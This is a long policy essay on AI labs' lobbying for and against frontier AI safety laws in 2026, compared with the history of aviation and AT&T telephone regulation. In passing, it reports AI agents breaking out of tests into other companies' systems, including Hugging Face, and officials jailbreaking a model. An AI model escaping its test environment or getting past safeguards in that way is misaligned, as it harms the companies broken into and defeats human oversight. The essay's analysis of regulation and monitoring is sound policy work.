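In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI already bore the expense it was asking California to impose, and said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

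In September, OpenAI's policy chief asked Congress for national requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also wanted companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models had broken into. That would partly fill the gap in California's law for break-ins that hurt nobody, but the notice would go to the victim, so the public might still not hear of the break-in.

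The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory safety gates before deployment among OpenAI's requests. But Lehane described such a gate only as OpenAI's practice for its model Astra. He asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, without proposing that any official have the power to order either.

Three days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate. Anthropic promised to carry out the first proposal, the only one it could do alone, and Altman agreed to match that promise. OpenAI was already lobbying for the antitrust protection that coordination might require.

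### Whether risk, public anger or state laws moved OpenAI

OpenAI had begun to change before the break-ins became public, which helps to separate the explanations. Its June blueprint proposed federal testing led by CAISI, with compulsory audits and incident reports. On July 15, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane used the term "reverse federalism" for a strategy in which states pass similar laws that together become a national standard for Congress to adopt.

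The spread of state laws best explains this first change. By then the attempt to freeze state legislation had failed in the Senate, and three large states had acted. A lab that can't prevent state laws has good reason to want them to be similar. Lehane's position in July was still defensive, because in the same article he warned against "mission creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security to federal experts.

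In June, the US government forced Anthropic's Fable offline, which gave labs another reason to want federal rules. Lehane wrote that labs needed "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing.

The break-ins explain the second change better. By September OpenAI was endorsing SB 813, a California bill that creates a process for approving outside assessors, although it still preferred to leave such assessments to the federal government. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills, and said it changed its position because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities. The monitoring and notice rules OpenAI wanted also match what had gone wrong in July. But it could equally have requested them to repair its reputation with regulators. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only whether the governor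 signed them.

Public anger fits the timing less well, because most Americans already wanted more regulation months before OpenAI made its strongest requests. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Public opinion probably mattered more through the state legislators who responded to it.

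None of the three explains Anthropic's support for SB 53, which it endorsed in September 2025, before any state had enacted such a law and ten months before the break-ins. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so complying with the law would take little extra work. It may have feared the danger, wanted competitors to meet the same standard, or both.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million. The draft would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, several times its current budget.

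In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It also reported that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override. In mid-June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

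Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills because up to eight House committees would otherwise have had to consider it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The break-in gave the bill's supporters an example, but they had already published most of the ideas in June.

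| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No state rules on model development for three years | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Stricter state laws survive |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Licensed "independent verification organizations" | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |

(Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems with little human involvement.)

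The July bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules and receive incident reports. The bill defines critical safety incidents to include "loss of control", and the official summary does not limit this to cases where someone is hurt, so an agent breaking out of a test and into another company's systems would probably count. According to Crowell & Moring, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

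Trahan published the November outline 16 days after Democrats won the House. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, told a panel in December that even a temporary freeze would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith.

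In OpenAI's September call, Lehane urged Congress to act "before it adjourns", which meant before the Republican majority left office. A law passed then would probably have limited the states much more than one passed in 2027. Lehane also wrote that similar state laws need not mean "freezing requirements in place". The deadline suited OpenAI whether it wanted to limit the states or was alarmed by its own models and wanted quick action.

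### What the labs spent on lobbying

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, a record for each company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Adding the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives nine-month totals of $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI.

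OpenAI and Anthropic both started out spending almost nothing on lobbying. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in that year's third quarter, while Meta spent $5.1 million. Google still spends more than either lab, regularly over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

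Federal lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company discussed but not which side it took. Anthropic's included export controls, child safety and a bill to make data centres pay for the electricity costs they cause. OpenAI's included copyright, cyber tests for frontier models and safety oversight. Anthropic has supported binding rules more consistently than OpenAI and spends more on lobbying, so a large lobbying budget doesn't mean a company opposes regulation. The filings omit lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed all frontier safety laws so far.

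### Political committees and the November elections

People close to the labs spent far more on elections than the labs spent on lobbying. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. That is more than 13 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in nine months. Brockman also backs Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules. It started with more than $100 million, some of it from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

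Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the advocacy arm of Public First, a rival network that favours stricter AI rules. The two networks opposed each other in several primaries. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee win her primary. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, lost a House primary after the industry spent heavily against him.

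Both networks mostly withdrew from competitive races before November. Leading the Future mainly supported candidates in safe seats, so it could claim dozens of winners, but most of its candidates in close races lost. A linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republican House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, each lost after receiving more than $500,000. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.

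The money may have had an effect despite these results. Democrats won almost everywhere, so Graham might have lost regardless of who paid for her advertisements. Money can also influence politicians it is never spent against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety. Bores's defeat could do that. But the November results should weaken the effect, because several Democrats won by campaigning against data centres.

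Brockman spent his own money, and OpenAI's policy staff supported state bills that the committees he funded might have opposed. Even so, his donations are hard to separate from the company he helps run. The New York Times reported that he dropped a planned further donation of $25 million to the network in September, the same month OpenAI called for mandatory rules. That decision fits a change of approach, although he may have had other reasons.

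### Research on the industry's influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, meaning that companies help decide which problems officials discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named the industry's influence over academic research, and nine named its control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none.

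That concern fits the campaign for a moratorium better than it fits OpenAI's later requests. But interviews with 17 people record only what informed observers believe. They can't establish how often a channel works or whether it changed a law, and they predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to avoid oversight. A lab that designs its own tests may persuade officials to rely on them instead of writing independent rules. For example, OpenAI's letter to California offered a voluntary testing agreement in place of state requirements. Yew and Judge's legal analysis and examples show how a safety measure could serve this purpose, but not that a company adopted one for that reason.

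In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were using public comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

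This is evidence against one theory of capture, but Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments alone give it little support. Their business category covers far more than the frontier labs, and they left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. A citation doesn't show that an official read the source, and a company that can meet the commerce secretary in person has less need to cite sources in a public comment. Congress and state legislatures, which write the laws discussed here, don't have to collect comments this way.

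### Who would bear the cost of the rules OpenAI wants

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules in California could become a "moat" around established labs, because smaller developers would have to pay for staff and technology for monitoring. The Next Web notes that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on OpenAI's September list. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, telling California that large companies could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not.

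California exempts smaller developers, which addresses much of this charge. Lehane also wanted the federal rules to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced labs, and said they should not become a way to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kimura's concern would become serious if legislators later lowered the thresholds.

The June draft's threshold would have covered Google, Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rules could still hurt a large competitor that has spent less on monitoring, as a good safety rule also would.

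Some of these rules would bind OpenAI too. A duty to notify victims would have applied to its break-in at Hugging Face, and compulsory monitoring would stop it from dropping safeguards to save money when a competitor gets ahead. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would go further than either rule by letting an official stop a profitable model. The labs' lobbying on that clause will be better evidence of what they are willing to accept than their support for rules they already follow.

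## Aviation: an industry that asked for a federal regulator

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would let an official keep an AI model off the market. American aviation companies accepted a similar power over aircraft a century ago, and many had asked for it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave civil aviation its first federal regulator. In 1938 the airlines backed a second law, which protected them from competition.

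### Why the industry wanted rules

In the early years of flight, a person could build an aeroplane in the backyard and carry paying passengers without a licence or an airworthiness certificate, according to The Voluntaryist's *Chaos in the Air?*. The industry's trade body, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, counted 1,200 civilian aeroplanes in 1922, TIME's *Aeronautics* reported. Established companies flew half of them and had 12 accidents, injuring seven people. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old government planes cheaply and neglected repairs, had 122, injuring 100. If these pilots flew the other half, they had about ten times as many accidents per plane as the companies.

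The chamber used these figures to ask Congress for a law. It had an interest in blaming the gypsy fliers, because licensing would raise its rivals' costs, and its figures didn't account for how far each group flew. But careful, established companies also had no simple way to prove that they were safer, because the public, TIME noted, seemed to accept every machine as airworthy and every pilot as skilled. Only an outside authority could easily solve that problem.

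The companies badly needed customers. By 1924 the chamber counted only 60 remaining operators, and the early passenger services had all failed because of high operating costs, according to Parks (2010). In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs also cites public scepticism and a lack of airports and liability insurance. Without insurance, a single crash could ruin an airline and its investors.

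Missing state rules were probably a bigger problem than conflicting ones. Downs writes that states were slow to act, although some had passed laws by March 1926, when the trade magazine now called Aviation Week (1926) began printing them every week. The same issue reported that pilots disagreed about legislation. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", which Downs considers not quite accurate. But *A Historical Perspective*, an official history, says industry leaders pressed President Coolidge for the law because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

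### What the 1926 Act required

U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1926) told the secretary of commerce to:

- register aircraft and rate their airworthiness, with the power to demand a design's calculations and materials;
- examine pilots and mechanics;
- set traffic rules, such as safe altitudes;
- investigate accidents and publish their causes.

Anyone who flew without a required certificate or broke the traffic rules faced a $500 penalty, and officials could seize the aircraft if its owner or commander was responsible. The secretary could refuse or revoke a certificate, but the applicant or holder could demand a public hearing. The secretary then had 20 days to hold the hearing and 10 more to decide, or the refusal became invalid. By comparison, in June 2026 the same department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix its models or withdraw them.

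Congress also had to decide how far federal law should reach into the states, a question that now divides supporters of a federal AI law. The House bill covered flights within a single state. The final Act required federal licences only for interstate and international flying, but applied federal traffic rules to everyone using the airways. According to Downs, the states never used the power this left them.

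In return for accepting inspection, companies got lighted airways, radio beacons and weather reports at public expense. They also got a regulator from their own ranks. William MacCracken, the first head of the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, had been general counsel of an airmail carrier and had helped draft the law, according to *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, from today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. His office consulted pilots, operators and manufacturers before its first regulations took effect on December 31, 1926. It had approved nine aircraft designs by June 1927 and 287 by January 1930.

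The manufacturers' enthusiasm weakened when rules got in the way of sales. After MacCracken left in October 1929, they asked his successor to let students take flying lessons without a permit or a physical exam. They wanted this to relieve their "marketing distress", according to another article in the same series, TIME's *Aeronautics*. This fits an industry that valued safety rules largely because they brought in customers.

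### Whether flying became safer

Flying grew quickly under the new rules, and American planes covered 225 million miles in 1930, according to *The Aircraft Year Book for 1931* (Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America, 1931). It is much harder to show that flying also became safer. The chamber's 1922 figures do not include miles flown, so they can't give an accident rate to compare with later years. The government's list, *Aircraft accidents* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1931), starts on the day Coolidge signed the Act and includes only accidents the department knew about. Better reporting alone could have made flying look more dangerous after 1926.

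Later figures show that airline safety improved unevenly. In 1939, nine passengers died while the airlines flew about 733 million passenger miles, or one death for every 81 million, according to TIME's *Science* (1940). But 1936 and 1937 had been far worse than 1933, and 1938 was no better. Only two crashes caused the nine deaths in 1939, so one more crash could have doubled the rate.

Aircraft and engines also improved in these years, and the beacons the Act paid for may have saved as many lives as the licences did. A better test would compare accidents per mile for licensed planes and for planes that flew within one state and needed no federal licence. That comparison would still be flawed, because careless pilots had the most reason to avoid inspection.

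### The 1938 Act and protection from competition

The second law followed a dispute over airmail contracts. Airlines couldn't cover their costs with passenger fares, so they depended on government contracts to carry mail. In 1930 the postmaster general asked MacCracken, by then a private lawyer for airlines, to chair meetings that would decide who got the routes. Most contracts went to three large companies, the forerunners of United, TWA and American, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Smaller operators complained, the Senate investigated, and in February 1934 the Roosevelt administration cancelled every airmail contract.

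Airlines bid for the new contracts, and some offered to fly at a loss to keep their routes. Their trade association, formed in 1936, campaigned for a federal law against what it considered ruinous competition. Congress responded with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which extended federal control beyond safety to the airlines' business, as EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* describes.

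| | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for starting an airline | Pilots and aircraft meet the safety standard | The airline must also show that the public needs its service |
| Routes | No exclusive right to an airway or airport | The regulator assigns each route |
| Fares | Companies set them | The regulator can reject or change them |
| Existing companies | They need the same licences as newcomers | They keep the routes they already fly |

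For the next four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board, which took over these economic powers in 1940, admitted smaller regional airlines but no new major one. The effect on fares was visible in California and Texas, where the board did not control airlines that flew only within the state. Pacific Southwest and later Southwest charged roughly half what the regulated airlines charged for similar distances. When Congress proposed ending these controls in the 1970s, most large airlines fought to keep them, though United was the main exception.

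Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules, so researchers can check whether safe flying depended on limiting competition. The figures below come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, and the last column shows fatal accidents divided by distance.

| Year | Aircraft miles | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
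| 1960 | 1.13 billion | 17 | 15.0 |
| 1975 | 2.48 billion | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1985 | 3.63 billion | 7 | 1.9 |
| 1999 (preliminary) | 6.79 billion | 2 | 0.3 |

The accident rate varies a lot from year to year and had been falling long before 1978, so the improvement can't be credited to deregulation. But traffic almost tripled between 1975 and 1999 without a lasting rise in fatal accidents, and accidents of all kinds rose only from 37 to 52. The airlines had wanted both safety regulation and protection from competition, and the public therefore needed only the safety regulation.

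The same distinction can help in judging an AI bill. Under a safety law, any newcomer that passes the tests may enter the market, however many competitors it has. But the 1938 Act allowed the regulator to reject an airline whose pilots and aircraft met every safety standard, because existing airlines already served the route.

### When the manufacturer's employees do the regulator's work

The 1926 Act let the secretary accept safety reports from a manufacturer's own qualified employees. Today the FAA authorises companies to set up units whose staff, paid by the company, check designs on the FAA's behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than an outsider could, and without them the FAA would need a far larger staff. In the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50.

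Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor gave false readings and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and made it more powerful during development.

A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees working on the FAA's behalf. In September 2020 the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sided with the company against their own specialists. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

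The investigators did not agree that delegation itself was to blame. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department judged the system sound but recommended improvements. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. A regulator that lacks expertise can hardly avoid delegating, but delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator knows only what the manufacturer chooses to tell it.

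### Amodei's agency for AI

On June 10, 2026, Dario Amodei asked the US government to block dangerous AI models much as it keeps unsafe aircraft from flying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). He made the request two days before the government forced Fable offline, but Anthropic was already in a dispute with officials over access to Mythos.

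Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence now justifies going beyond the disclosure laws Anthropic supported in 2025. He wants models above a computing threshold to undergo compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. If a model posed an unacceptable level of any of these risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

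Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include a well-funded lab with few customers. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Fines would rise with global revenue.

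The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking a model. Axios described the agency Amodei proposed as able to stop a release "from Day 1", but Anthropic offers this power as one of several options and says policymakers could begin with something lighter. In its main option, the agency would act only after identifying a specific violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Another option would make the agency go to court first.

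This resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than its power to approve one. The FAA must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but nothing in Anthropic's framework clearly requires the evaluator to finish before a model is released. Anthropic's framework would still be stronger than OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, in which an evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

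The proposal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic fears the danger, because the agency could stop Anthropic's own models. The company also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress adopts rules at least as strong as the strictest in its framework, and it probably wouldn't set that condition if it mainly wanted to avoid state regulation. The proposal offers less to small competitors, but its thresholds exempt them, and no clause would let the agency reject a new developer because the market already had enough.

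Anthropic would also bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, a stricter rule than aviation's. To discourage companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, it suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The evaluators would still start from the developer's own report, so they could miss what the FAA missed at Boeing. Their access to the models would help if they had the time and skill to use it.

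### How well the comparison with aviation holds

Aviation accidents were small, frequent and hard to hide, and the 134 counted in 1922 gave investigators plenty to learn from. AI has had serious incidents, including the break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies, but an AI system can do harm without the victim knowing what caused it. The worst outcomes Amodei fears have never happened, so regulators have no past cases to learn from.

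A duty to report smaller failures would help make up for this. Anthropic's framework would do little to create one because, like California's law, it counts loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The break-ins at three companies by Anthropic's own models would probably not have qualified. The framework would also exempt incident reports from public records laws, whereas the 1926 Act required the government to publish the causes of accidents.

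Engineers in 1926 could calculate the load on a wing and test whether the wing would hold it. AI evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they have no accepted way to show that it lacks one. British officials, for example, jailbroke Fable soon after its launch, despite long testing beforehand. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of rules, requirements that hardly matter could take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work. A licensing agency set up now would have to invent many of its tests while using them to judge models.

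Insurers are the weakest part of the comparison, because they were hesitant about aviation too. Bogardus (2005) quotes a standard policy of the period that excluded "upside-down flying, looping-the-loop, spinning" and other stunts. Such exclusions encourage safer flying but fall far short of a full set of engineering standards. Some insurers have similarly begun to exclude AI from general business policies. They could eventually require testing as a condition of cover, although a catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes might exceed what any private insurer could pay.

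Airlines in the 1920s also depended more on the public's trust to make money than the leading AI labs do now. They could not fill their planes, and a crash killed their own customers. The labs already have millions of users, and a model may harm people who never chose to use it, as happened at Hugging Face. AI labs therefore face less pressure from customers to accept a regulator than airlines did.

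## Telephones: AT&T's acceptance of regulation and monopoly

The telephone company AT&T asked for protection from competition a generation before American airlines won it in 1938, and offered to accept public regulation in return. AT&T headed the Bell System, a group of local telephone companies joined by its long-distance lines.

### After the patents expired

Alexander Graham Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies and rural cooperatives then began offering telephone service, often in places the Bell System had neglected. The Bell System's share of American telephones fell from nearly all to 55.5 percent in 1902 and 49.2 percent in 1907, according to Yamaguchi's *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*, a Japanese study of the company in this period.

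Prices fell too. The average Bell telephone brought in about $70 a year from local service in 1895 and $31 in 1909. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, denied that competition was the cause. He pointed out that Bell's charges had dropped by almost the same percentage in cities where it had no competitor, and attributed the drop to lower costs. But Bell may have cut prices in those cities to keep independents from entering.

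The competing systems usually did not connect. If a town had 600 subscribers with Bell and 400 with an independent company, a Bell customer could call 599 people and an independent's customer 399. A shop that wanted to reach everyone had to pay for two telephones, and a newcomer who could afford only one had good reason to choose the larger system.

### Vail's bargain

Vail wanted a single national system, run by AT&T and supervised by the state. He told shareholders in his report for 1910 that regulation by permanent commissions "has come and come to stay", as the newspaper article *Control and Publicity for Public Service Corporations* reported at the time. The libertarian site Mises Wire quotes another line from that report: "Effective, aggressive competition, and regulation and control are inconsistent with each other."

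AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, accepted that a commission could stop overcharging and limit profits to a fair return. In exchange, he wanted protection from competitors that served only the profitable customers and left AT&T to serve the rest. He also wanted regulators to let the company's managers run it.

Vail also welcomed commissions as a defense against state ownership. Many European governments ran their own telephone systems, and some Americans wanted their government to do the same. Vail wrote that "state ownership is doomed" if regulation gave the public the same benefits.

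The town example supports part of Vail's case, since subscribers gain when they can all call each other. But a law requiring the two companies to connect their lines would also have achieved that, while leaving them to compete for customers. Vail insisted that a connected system also needed common control. That conclusion suited AT&T, and Stigler's theory predicts that an established company will want to limit entry.

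### The Kingsbury Commitment

From 1907, Vail bought competitors wherever he legally could. In July 1913 the Justice Department sued over AT&T's purchase of a long-distance competitor in the Pacific Northwest, and a larger case looked possible. Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the government to own the network.

On December 19, 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general, offering to change the company's conduct. President Wilson welcomed the offer the same day, writing that it was "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" (Wilson, 1913, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*). AT&T volunteered in roughly the sense that OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-5.6, since both companies had already seen an example of the alternative to volunteering.

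Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* lists three promises:

- **Western Union.** AT&T would sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in the country's dominant telegraph company, which it had bought in 1909.
- **Acquisitions.** It would stop buying competing telephone companies whenever the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator of interstate telephone service, objected.
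- **Connection.** It would let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines.

Selling Western Union was a real sacrifice for AT&T, though it took nothing from the company's telephone business. Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* puts the value of the stock at $30 million. The financier George Perkins thought the public would lose too, and complained that the government was disrupting an arrangement that had given people cheap overnight telegrams (Jane Addams Digital Edition's *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913)).

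AT&T's promise on acquisitions was weaker than it looked. The Mackinac Center describes it differently, as a pledge to sell as many lines as AT&T bought. Under those terms, AT&T and an independent company could trade exchanges until each had a town to itself. Subscribers then needed only one telephone but could no longer choose their company.

The promise to connect covered only long-distance calls. An independent's customers could now reach other cities over AT&T's lines but still could not call Bell subscribers in their own city. AT&T had for years connected, by contract, independents that did not compete with it. The number of telephones connected this way roughly doubled between the end of 1907 and the end of 1909, to 1.55 million. The commitment extended that policy to competitors, who then had less reason to build their own long-distance networks.

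### From federal control to the break-up

Burleson got his wish during the First World War. The Post Office controlled the telephone system from August 1, 1918, to August 1, 1919, though the companies' managers largely continued to run it. Within a month Burleson ordered a charge for connecting new subscribers, and in December he set new long-distance rates. Public ownership became less popular, and AT&T got higher rates without asking each state for them.

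In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the ICC approved them. The ICC approved nearly all of AT&T's requests. By the mid-1930s AT&T had about four fifths of the country's telephones. Its share of long distance eventually reached 98 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast.

AT&T got on well with its regulators. In 1927 its president, Walter Gifford, congratulated the state commissioners on the results of "your regulation and our operation" (Gifford, in *Speech by Walter S. Gifford*). The number of telephones in the country had tripled in 20 years, from about 6 million partly connected ones in 1907 to over 18 million. Bell's own telephones had increased about tenfold in the 12 years of competition before 1907, although a new technology usually grows fastest at the start.

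The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal supervision to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Clarence Dill, the senator who led work on the bill, later recalled that AT&T's lobbyists had turned most of his committee against giving the agency power over rates. In response, he proposed investigating the company. Days later, a leading opponent offered to let the bill pass if Dill dropped the inquiry. Dill kept the power over rates in the bill and did not pursue the investigation.

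This is one man's flattering account of his own tactics, but it is consistent with AT&T's praise for regulation and its resistance to the part that could cost it money. Dill also thought the FCC took more than 30 years to regulate telephone rates seriously. In 1967 the FCC ruled that AT&T's profit should not exceed about 7.5 percent of the value of its property.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, accusing AT&T of using its local monopolies to obstruct competitors in long distance and equipment. AT&T settled and, on January 1, 1984, gave up its local companies, which became seven regional ones. AT&T's share of the long-distance market then fell from about 90 percent to below 60 percent in roughly a decade.

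### Did regulation create the monopoly?

Adam Thierer blames government policy in his article "Unnatural Monopoly," which Mises Wire quotes. In his account, Vail turned AT&T from competition to consolidation and made "the befriending of policymakers and regulators" one of his main goals. The Mackinac Center adds that the emphasis on connection strengthened AT&T's control. The independents had won half the market without regulators' help, so a monopoly was not inevitable in 1907.

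The economic historians David Weiman and Richard Levin put more weight on AT&T's conduct. They found that Southern Bell, AT&T's company in the South, priced below cost where it had competitors, built long-distance lines ahead of demand and kept competing exchanges isolated. It also lobbied for local rules that weakened its competitors, so their evidence partly supports Thierer. The telephone historian Milton Mueller stresses that subscribers disliked paying for two systems, which gave unification public support.

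AT&T's own figures for 1909 weaken Vail's claim that competition gave the public nothing. Cities with competing systems had 10.4 telephones per 100 people, after a 15 percent deduction for people with two telephones. Cities where Bell had no competitor had 9.8, although they were larger. With a 20 percent deduction, which Vail thought more accurate, the two groups were almost equal. By then, competition had neither held back nor clearly sped up the spread of the telephone.

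AT&T began to recover before federal regulators had much power, so the independents probably weakened because of its purchases and the advantages of a large network. Regulation better explains why AT&T's position lasted. The 1921 Act let it absorb competitors legally, and regulators long kept new companies out of the long-distance market, where competition worked once they allowed it.

### What AI labs may already do together

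AT&T asked for relief from antitrust law so that it could merge, while AI labs sought relief in 2026 so that they could coordinate on safety, possibly by agreeing to slow down.

American law already allows competitors to cooperate a good deal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, but courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Labs can also share warnings about dangerous behaviour, although the legal risk grows if they exchange prices or launch plans.

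Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as restricting output, because competitors would be agreeing when to withhold products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

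A safety argument may not protect the labs from antitrust liability, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab that guessed wrong could owe three times the damages it caused.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create an exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The table compares the bill with current law as Felstead reads it.

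| Kind of pause | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| One lab stops on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement | No change |
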